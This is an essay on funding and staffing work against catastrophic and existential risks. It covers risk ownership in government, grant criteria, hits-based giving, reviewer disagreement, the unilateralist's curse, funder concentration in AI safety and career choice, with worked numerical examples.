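Governments should build a capacity into their general emergency system if it works in much the same way whatever caused the disaster, and if ordinary emergencies keep it in use. Phone alerts are a good example. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office sent two alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a storm. The same system could warn people about a chemical leak or an attack, and its operators learn what needs fixing each time they use it. Crisis centres, trained local responders, backup generators and basic medical stockpiles also meet both conditions.

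A dedicated programme is better when the work requires specialists or has little use in ordinary emergencies. Managing floods does not teach people how to verify a nuclear treaty, track asteroids, test AI models for dangerous abilities or screen orders for DNA. Most prevention is better suited to a dedicated programme because it has to act on a particular cause.

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports on a programme for biological threats, which regularly top the national risk register. The programme is separate from the all-hazards plan. The Cabinet Office describes progress on all 15 of its outcomes, which is encouraging, but this is the government's assessment of its own programme.

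Food production without sunlight would help in several kinds of catastrophe, but no ordinary emergency calls for it, so emergency planners who have to deal with floods every winter will keep putting it off. It needs its own small budget and a team that nobody can reassign to ordinary emergencies such as storms.

### Risks that no ministry owns

Often no ministry is clearly responsible for work of this kind. A nuclear winter would involve the ministries for defence, agriculture, energy and trade, and each could reasonably assume that another was in charge. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* argues that no government yet systematically tries to understand global catastrophic risk, and proposes starting with an assessment like the one Congress ordered.

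Britain assigns each risk in its national assessment to a lead department, and the Cabinet Office shares the leadership for crises that could affect the whole of society. According to Parallel Parliament, a committee of the National Security Council oversees the work, and the Cabinet Office reports to Parliament every year. The weakness of this system is that a risk missing from the assessment, or included only in a milder form, may have no department responsible for it.

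In the United States, the 2022 Act assigned the catastrophic risk assessment to the Department of Homeland Security. The 2025 order, which does not mention the Act, made the president's national security adviser responsible for the new risk register. The government could therefore produce two assessments, and neither the department nor the adviser would have to use the other's findings.

Most of these gaps would close if the central office that coordinates emergencies were responsible for every catastrophic risk until it formally assigned that risk to a department. The department should receive money with the responsibility, because a minister who has to pay for preparation out of an existing budget will usually protect current services first. Independent experts, such as those on Britain's trial panels, should then check the plans and report to the legislature as well as to the department,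 because the department has little reason to publicise its own failures.

Governments that fund new laboratories and institutes still need to make someone responsible for acting on their warnings. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes a British strategy of creating bodies outside existing departments to study and use AI. Such bodies can hire quickly and speak more freely, but they cannot close an airport or ration food. If the new biosecurity laboratory detected an unfamiliar pathogen on a Friday night, somebody in government would need the authority to act before Monday, and would need to know in advance that the decision was theirs.

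## Choosing teams, individuals and one's own role

If a laboratory detects an unfamiliar pathogen, the value of its warning depends on whether its scientists are right and whether officials trust them. A funder who has chosen a risk and a layer of defence must therefore also choose whom to fund. People who want to do the work themselves must similarly decide in which job they would be most useful.

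### What to look for in a team

Many funders publish the standards they apply. A group of foundations that jointly fund nuclear work asks for a "clear, plausible link" between a project's activities and lower risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Second Call for Proposals*, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving advanced AI, considers whether the team can carry out its plan, whether someone else would soon do very similar work, whether the work could cause harm, and whether the cost is reasonable. Funders of existential-risk work should also ask how much more money the team could use well and whether its sponsors could influence its findings.

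| Criterion | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path to lower risk | Who would act differently because of this work? | The plan ends when the team publishes a report |
| Track record | What have these people finished, and what came of it? | The people behind the past successes have left |
| Ability to execute | Who will do each part of the work? | The most important posts are empty |
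| Room for more funding | What would change with half the money, or twice as much? | The team gives the same plan for any sum |
| Independence | Who else pays, and could they delay or block publication? | One company provides most of the income |
| Possible harm | Who could misuse the results? | Nobody on the team has thought about it |

A causal path is easiest to judge as a series of steps. Suppose a team wants $1 million to design a test of whether a city could supply drinking water for 30 days without mains power. The funder thinks the team has a 70 per cent chance of producing a usable test. A government would then have a 30 per cent chance of adopting it, and officials would have a 50 per cent chance of fixing the faults it exposed:

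70% × 30% × 50% = 10.5%

Better engineers might raise the chance of a usable test to 90 per cent, and the overall chance of success to 13.5 per cent. A colleague who had run a city's water supply might double the chance of adoption, and raise the overall chance to 21 per cent. The most useful track record is therefore one that bears on the weakest step. A checklist that added up points would hide this, because high marks for engineering could make up for a plan that no government would adopt.

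Skill doesn't offset possible harm, so the two need to be assessed separately. A very capable team would carry out a dangerous project more effectively than a weak one.

A team's past success is not enough to decide how much more money it should get. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as Smith reported. Coefficient Giving says its staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. A donor with another $1 million should ask what the money would let Redwood do that it cannot already do. If it would add very little, the money would probably achieve more with a slightly weaker team that has no large backer.

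### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy used the term "hits-based giving" for accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. Suppose a funder can make ten grants of $5 million each. A dependable project removes 0.5 basis points of existential risk. A speculative project has a 10 per cent chance of removing 10 basis points and otherwise achieves nothing, so it removes 1 basis point on average.

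Ten speculative grants would remove 10 basis points on average, twice as much as ten dependable ones. But the chance that all ten speculative grants would fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A funder who would lose her job after ten failures might therefore choose the dependable grants.

The comparison depends on the estimated 10 per cent chance of success. If the true chance is below 5 per cent, the dependable projects are better, but a funder may take a long time to find this out. The table shows how often she would see an unbroken run of failures.

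| Failures in a row | If 10% of projects succeed | If 4% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 66% |
| 20 | 12% | 44% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 20% |

Ten failures are weak evidence that she has overestimated her projects, but 40 are strong evidence. This test works only if she decides in advance what would count as a success, such as a government adopting a rule developed in the project.

Advocates of hits-based giving often cite Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the early research on the contraceptive pill. Such examples show that one grant can change the world, but people remember them because they worked, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving tells Smith that its early bets on AI "have aged really well", but this also calls for caution because he helped choose what the organisation funds. Redwood's role in investigating the break-in at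 Hugging Face is better evidence, because OpenAI, rather than Redwood's funder, asked for its help.

Hits-based giving also assumes that a failed project only wastes money. If each speculative project in the example had a 5 per cent chance of adding 10 basis points of risk, its average benefit would fall from 1 basis point to 0.5, no better than that of the dependable project.

### Can reviewers pick the best proposals?

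Most research on grant selection comes from medicine. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the grant review panels of the US National Institutes of Health and gave the same applications to several reviewers. The reviewers' scores showed almost no agreement. But all the applications had already won funding, so they were probably of similar quality. Reviewers may still be able to recognise a poor proposal even if they cannot rank good ones.

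Evaluators of existential-risk grants also reach very different conclusions. In 2025, twelve of them, in three groups called tracks, advised Jaan Tallinn on his donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, of which only nine drew money from all three tracks and 33 from just one.

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track |
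|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS (AI safety research) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 |
| MIRI (AI risk) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| GovAI (AI governance) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |

The disagreement was smaller than these figures suggest. The tracks had different aims, and an evaluator who likes a project may give it nothing if someone else has already funded it. The figures for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are especially hard to interpret because two of the six Main track evaluators ran it, and the process has barred evaluators from funding organisations where they have a conflict of interest. Even so, an applicant's result clearly depended a good deal on who read the application.

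One response is to fund people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses scientists, supports them for years at a time and tolerates early failure. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, including winners of early-career prizes. NIH grants were usually shorter and tied to a stated project. The institute's scientists went on to publish far more papers that ranked among the most cited. They also published more papers that received fewer citations than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect if they were taking larger risks.

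The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so it may have noticed promise that the study's data did not capture. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the freedom to change direction, the longer support and the amount of money.

Another response is to hold a lottery among the proposals that pass a basic check, as the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have done for some grants. If reviewers can reject the worst half but cannot rank the rest, choosing at random from the better half does not lower quality and saves the time they would spend arguing. There is little evidence yet on whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. They are most attractive when many decent proposals compete for a few places. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for example, reports that the fund chose 11 projects from more than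 100 proposals. A funder hoping for a rare, exceptional success has less reason to use a lottery, because it could discard the one proposal an expert would have recognised as outstanding.

Team size may matter too. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams were more likely to produce work that changed the direction of a field, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This is a correlation, and large teams may take on different problems. Still, the finding suggests that a funder looking for new ideas about AI safety should keep some money for small groups, and that large groups may be better suited to testing known methods on expensive computers.

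These results apply only partly to existential risk. Reviewers probably disagree at least as much about disasters that have never happened as they do about medicine, so fine rankings should be just as doubtful here. The case for funding people applies less well, because the Howard Hughes institute chose among scientists with long publication records, whereas many applicants for AI safety work are early in their careers. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research lowers a risk. Tolerating failure is riskier in work on dangerous pathogens, where a failed project could do much more harm than a failed medical study, which usually only wastes money.

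### How four funders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method suits a hits-based approach. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant and how that changes as the applicant receives more. A program then allocates money from each evaluator in turn, giving it to the applicant for which her estimate of the next dollar's value is highest. The evaluators discuss the result, revise their estimates and run the program again (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

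This differs from taking an average. Suppose three evaluators have $1 million each. One scores project P at 9 out of 10 and the other two score it at 2. All three score project Q at 5. The averages are 4.3 for P and 5 for Q, so a panel that funded only the top project would choose Q. When the evaluators take turns, the enthusiast gives her $1 million to P and the others give theirs to Q. The fund says it generally favours projects that excite at least one evaluator. In 2025 it added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's views, but that evaluator accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended.

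A single donor, Tallinn, still decides how far to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. In 2025 the fund expected the three Freedom track evaluators to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $14 million.

Coefficient Giving relies much more on its own staff. It has cut the number of people who must approve a grant and moved towards larger grants. It recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. It also encourages teams it trusts to plan for more computing and higher salaries, and has started Project Tailwind to find potential founders of new organisations, including employees of AI companies.

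Staff time partly explains the large grants. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants and donors, lists 226 AI safety grants made by Coefficient in 2025. Splitting Resolution's money into grants of $500,000 would have meant 320 more, over a year's work at that rate. This is a good practical reason to prefer a few large grants, but it isn't evidence that one large team will learn more than many small ones.

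The Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals falls between these two methods in size and speed. The foundation invites researchers, writers, builders and conveners to propose ways for "middle powers", influential countries other than the United States and China, to make advanced AI safer. It expects to award about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, according to its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Its six outside advisers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

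Donors without time to compare teams can use a pooled fund. The charity Giving What We Can runs one called the Risks and Resilience Fund, which since 2023 has followed the advice of two other funds that the charity had evaluated. Both are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the charity approached eight possible replacements, of which only Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons fund was ready for evaluation. The charity will therefore hold some or all of the donations it receives from October onwards until it completes more evaluations in early 2027.

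| | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, advised by several evaluators | Six to eight months for a full round |
| Coefficient Giving | Usually the investigator and one other person | 12 days in one case |
| Middle-powers call | Astralis, working with another funder, Macroscopic Ventures | Up to eight weeks |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Giving What We Can's researchers, following funds they have evaluated | Usually quarterly, but partly on hold until 2027 |

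### Speed or scrutiny

Scrutiny takes up applicants' time as well as funders'. In an earlier round, most applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation said they spent 20 to 30 hours on their proposals. If the nearly 500 applicants to the nuclear consortium's first call had each spent 25 hours, together they would have spent about seven years of full-time work competing for 12 grants. Starting with a short form saves time for everyone the funder would reject anyway. Astralis says its first form should take less than an hour. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, asked for only 300 words at first and invited the strongest applicants to write full proposals.

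Delay matters most when the work has a deadline. Suppose a technical project loses value steadily and will be worthless in three years, when transformative AI arrives. The project then loses 22 per cent of its value during an eight-month review. If half of quickly chosen grants are good, a slow review must raise that share to about 64 per cent to be worthwhile. If transformative AI is ten years away, the project loses 7 per cent of its value during the review, which then needs to raise the share to only 54 per cent.

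The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to combine speed with scrutiny. Trusted individuals called speculators can approve a small early grant before a full evaluation, and the fund says most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. In 2025 the organisations on the final list had already received about $6.7 million in early grants. Only $0.59 million of this, or 9 per cent, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended. This is encouraging, but it leaves out any organisation that received an early grant and then no recommendation at all, which would be the clearest kind of mistake.

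A large grant justifies more checking than a small one. If a thorough review has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a worthless grant, it saves $8 million on average when the grant is $160 million, but only $50,000 when the grant is $1 million. A quick decision is easiest to defend when the grant is small and the funder can decline to renew it.

Giving What We Can has a different reason to wait. Its donors rely on its claim to have checked the funds it recommends, so paying out before the checks are complete would remove much of what it offers. Meanwhile, some teams will wait several months for money they could use now. Donors who would rather not wait can still give directly to funds it lists but has not yet evaluated.

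Having too few staff can also keep a funder from examining grants closely. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026 with two staff working on it, while Coefficient will give about $1 billion with 70. If these rough guesses are close, each of the foundation's two staff would be responsible for $125 million a year, almost nine times as much as each person at Coefficient.

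### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each start a risky project, it will go ahead if even one of them wrongly thinks it is safe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, such as publishing a method that would help terrorists make a pathogen, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one will pay for it is:

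1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If one of ten funders backs a project that the other nine have refused, she is the most optimistic of the ten, and the others' refusal should make her doubt her own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position give weight to what the whole group would decide, for example by sharing information or voting.

But a voting rule would also block some of the unusual projects that hits-based giving depends on. The table compares the harmful project with a valuable but unusual one, whose value each funder has a 30 per cent chance of recognising.

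| Approval needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Valuable project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder in ten | 65% | 97% |
| Three funders in ten | 7% | 62% |

How much support a project needs from funders depends on how bad its worst outcome could be. One enthusiastic funder should be enough if the project can only waste money. If it could help someone cause a catastrophe, that funder should ask other funders why they declined and treat a serious safety objection as a reason to stop. The same applies to researchers deciding whether to publish. A process that favours projects one evaluator is enthusiastic about, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, therefore needs a separate check on projects that could do serious harm.

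### Dependence on a few funders

AI safety has the opposite problem, because a few funders set most of the agenda. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025, including some grants outside its main AI programmes, and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. Coefficient gave more than 70 per cent of the money on the bulletin's list, though its share may fall to a little over half in 2026 as other funders grow.

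A team that Coefficient turns down can apply elsewhere, but the alternatives are much smaller and sometimes rely on the same donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in 2026, plans to run the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times a year. Its first donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund much of the field. It may bring in new evaluators and make faster decisions, but so far it does little to reduce the field's dependence on existing donors.

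When a few donors provide most of the funding, general preparedness can receive very little. In 2025 the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on resilient foods, received $40,000 through Tallinn's main process, about 0.1% of the money distributed. The evaluators may have had good reasons, but if the few people who advise the main donors are wrong about food supplies, hardly anyone else is likely to correct the mistake.

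Funders also have more control over the agenda when they look for projects themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the organisation decided to move more staff time from that call to finding and filling gaps itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a committee in 2024 that makes some grants without applications (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). Looking for projects directly can produce organisations that no applicant would have proposed. It works less well for ideas the funder has not thought of, so at least part of the budget should stay open to applicants the funder does not know.

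Organisations that scrutinise AI companies have a more serious problem, because much of the new money will come from AI shares. A watchdog may avoid criticising the company that made its donors rich, even if no donor asks it to. Its findings could also lower that company's value, and with it the watchdog's own income. Yet Berger told Smith that a group like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

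One protection is to have someone else choose the grants. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today reported that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose. This is plausible because the institute already had its own process. But OpenAI provided roughly a fifth of the fund's total, so the institute may still worry about whether the company will give again. A similar concern applies to the AI Safety Fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI developers. The fund pays for tests of what AI agents could do to cause large-scale harm, and the results could embarrass the Forum's members.

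Funders can make teams less dependent on them by committing money for several years, giving teams a written right to publish, and helping them find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only if an organisation raises money from other people. A one-to-one pledge of $500,000 pays out in full only if outsiders give $500,000. Matching diversifies a team's income if the outsiders are new donors, but changes little if they would have given anyway.

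If a watchdog would close within months of losing its largest donor, money from a second donor could do more for its independence than the same sum from the first.

### Choosing one's own role

Individuals have to consider both the value of a topic and their own abilities. Personal fit is how well someone would do a job compared with other people who might do it. Replaceability is the extent to which others would do the work if that person did not.

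Suppose a microbiologist thinks an average researcher does 10 units of good a year in AI safety and 6 in biosecurity. She has offers in both fields. She would be a little below average in AI safety but well above average in biosecurity.

| | AI safety post | Biosecurity post |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by an average researcher | 10 | 6 |
| Her productivity compared with the average | 80% | 150% |
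| Good she would do | 8 | 9 |
| Good the next candidate would do | 7 | 5 |
| Difference she makes | 1 | 4 |

She should choose biosecurity, although she ranks it second as a topic. Her fit gives it a small lead over AI safety, and the lead becomes much larger because the AI safety team could hire another candidate who is almost as good as she is.

This calculation probably exaggerates replaceability. If she turns down the AI post, the next candidate takes it and leaves some other job undone. Coefficient says both fields have more promising projects than people, so that other job may be valuable. In the extreme case where each post would otherwise stay empty, she would do 8 units of good in AI safety and 9 in biosecurity, so biosecurity would still be slightly better. In the same case, the AI post would be better if she were an average AI researcher.

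Comparative advantage matters when several people can coordinate. Suppose Amara and Ben must divide two jobs between them. The table shows how much good each person would do in each job.

| | AI safety research | Planning emergency food supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Amara is better than Ben at both AI safety research and food supply planning, and she does more good in AI safety. But together they achieve 17 units if she plans food supplies and he does the AI research, compared with 13 if they swap jobs. A field can therefore lose a good deal by sending all its most capable people to the top-ranked risk. General preparedness is especially likely to suffer, because few people rank it first.

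Someone with good judgement might do more as a grantmaker than as a researcher, since Coefficient says its growth is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time. By the bulletin's estimates, each of Coefficient's AI safety staff handles about $14 million a year, so a person who could improve the use of that money by 1 per cent would add the equivalent of $140,000 a year. A good candidate may also be hard to replace at government safety institutes that struggle to keep experts.

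People who want to change fields may need money before anyone will hire them. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offers career funding and project grants for work on the danger that AI could let a few people control everyone else. In 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports independent researchers only if an established charity agrees to receive the money for them.

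### What training programmes report

Training programmes offer another way into existential-risk work. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports that most of its alumni go on to work in the field. But this finding comes from its own alumni surveys, and it also uses the results to attract applicants and donors.

Figures of this kind can overstate how many alumni stay in the field, because those who have left may be less likely to answer. If 100 people finish a programme, 50 reply and 40 of those work in AI safety, the programme can truthfully report that 80 per cent of respondents work in the field. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.

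A selective programme also admits people who were likely to succeed anyway. Suppose 80 of the 100 participants do enter the field, but 60 would have done so without the programme. If training costs $40,000 a person, each researcher appears to cost $50,000, but each additional researcher costs $200,000. That may still be good value. Programmes could provide much better evidence by following applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got one.

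Applicants should check how well a programme has worked for people with backgrounds like their own, since one that works well for recent computer science graduates may do little for a nurse or a civil servant. They can also test their fit for a field before giving up a job. A microbiologist curious about AI safety could spend a few weekends reproducing a published result and ask someone in the field to judge it. If she finds the work dull or makes slow progress, that is evidence about her fit, which rankings of risks don't measure.
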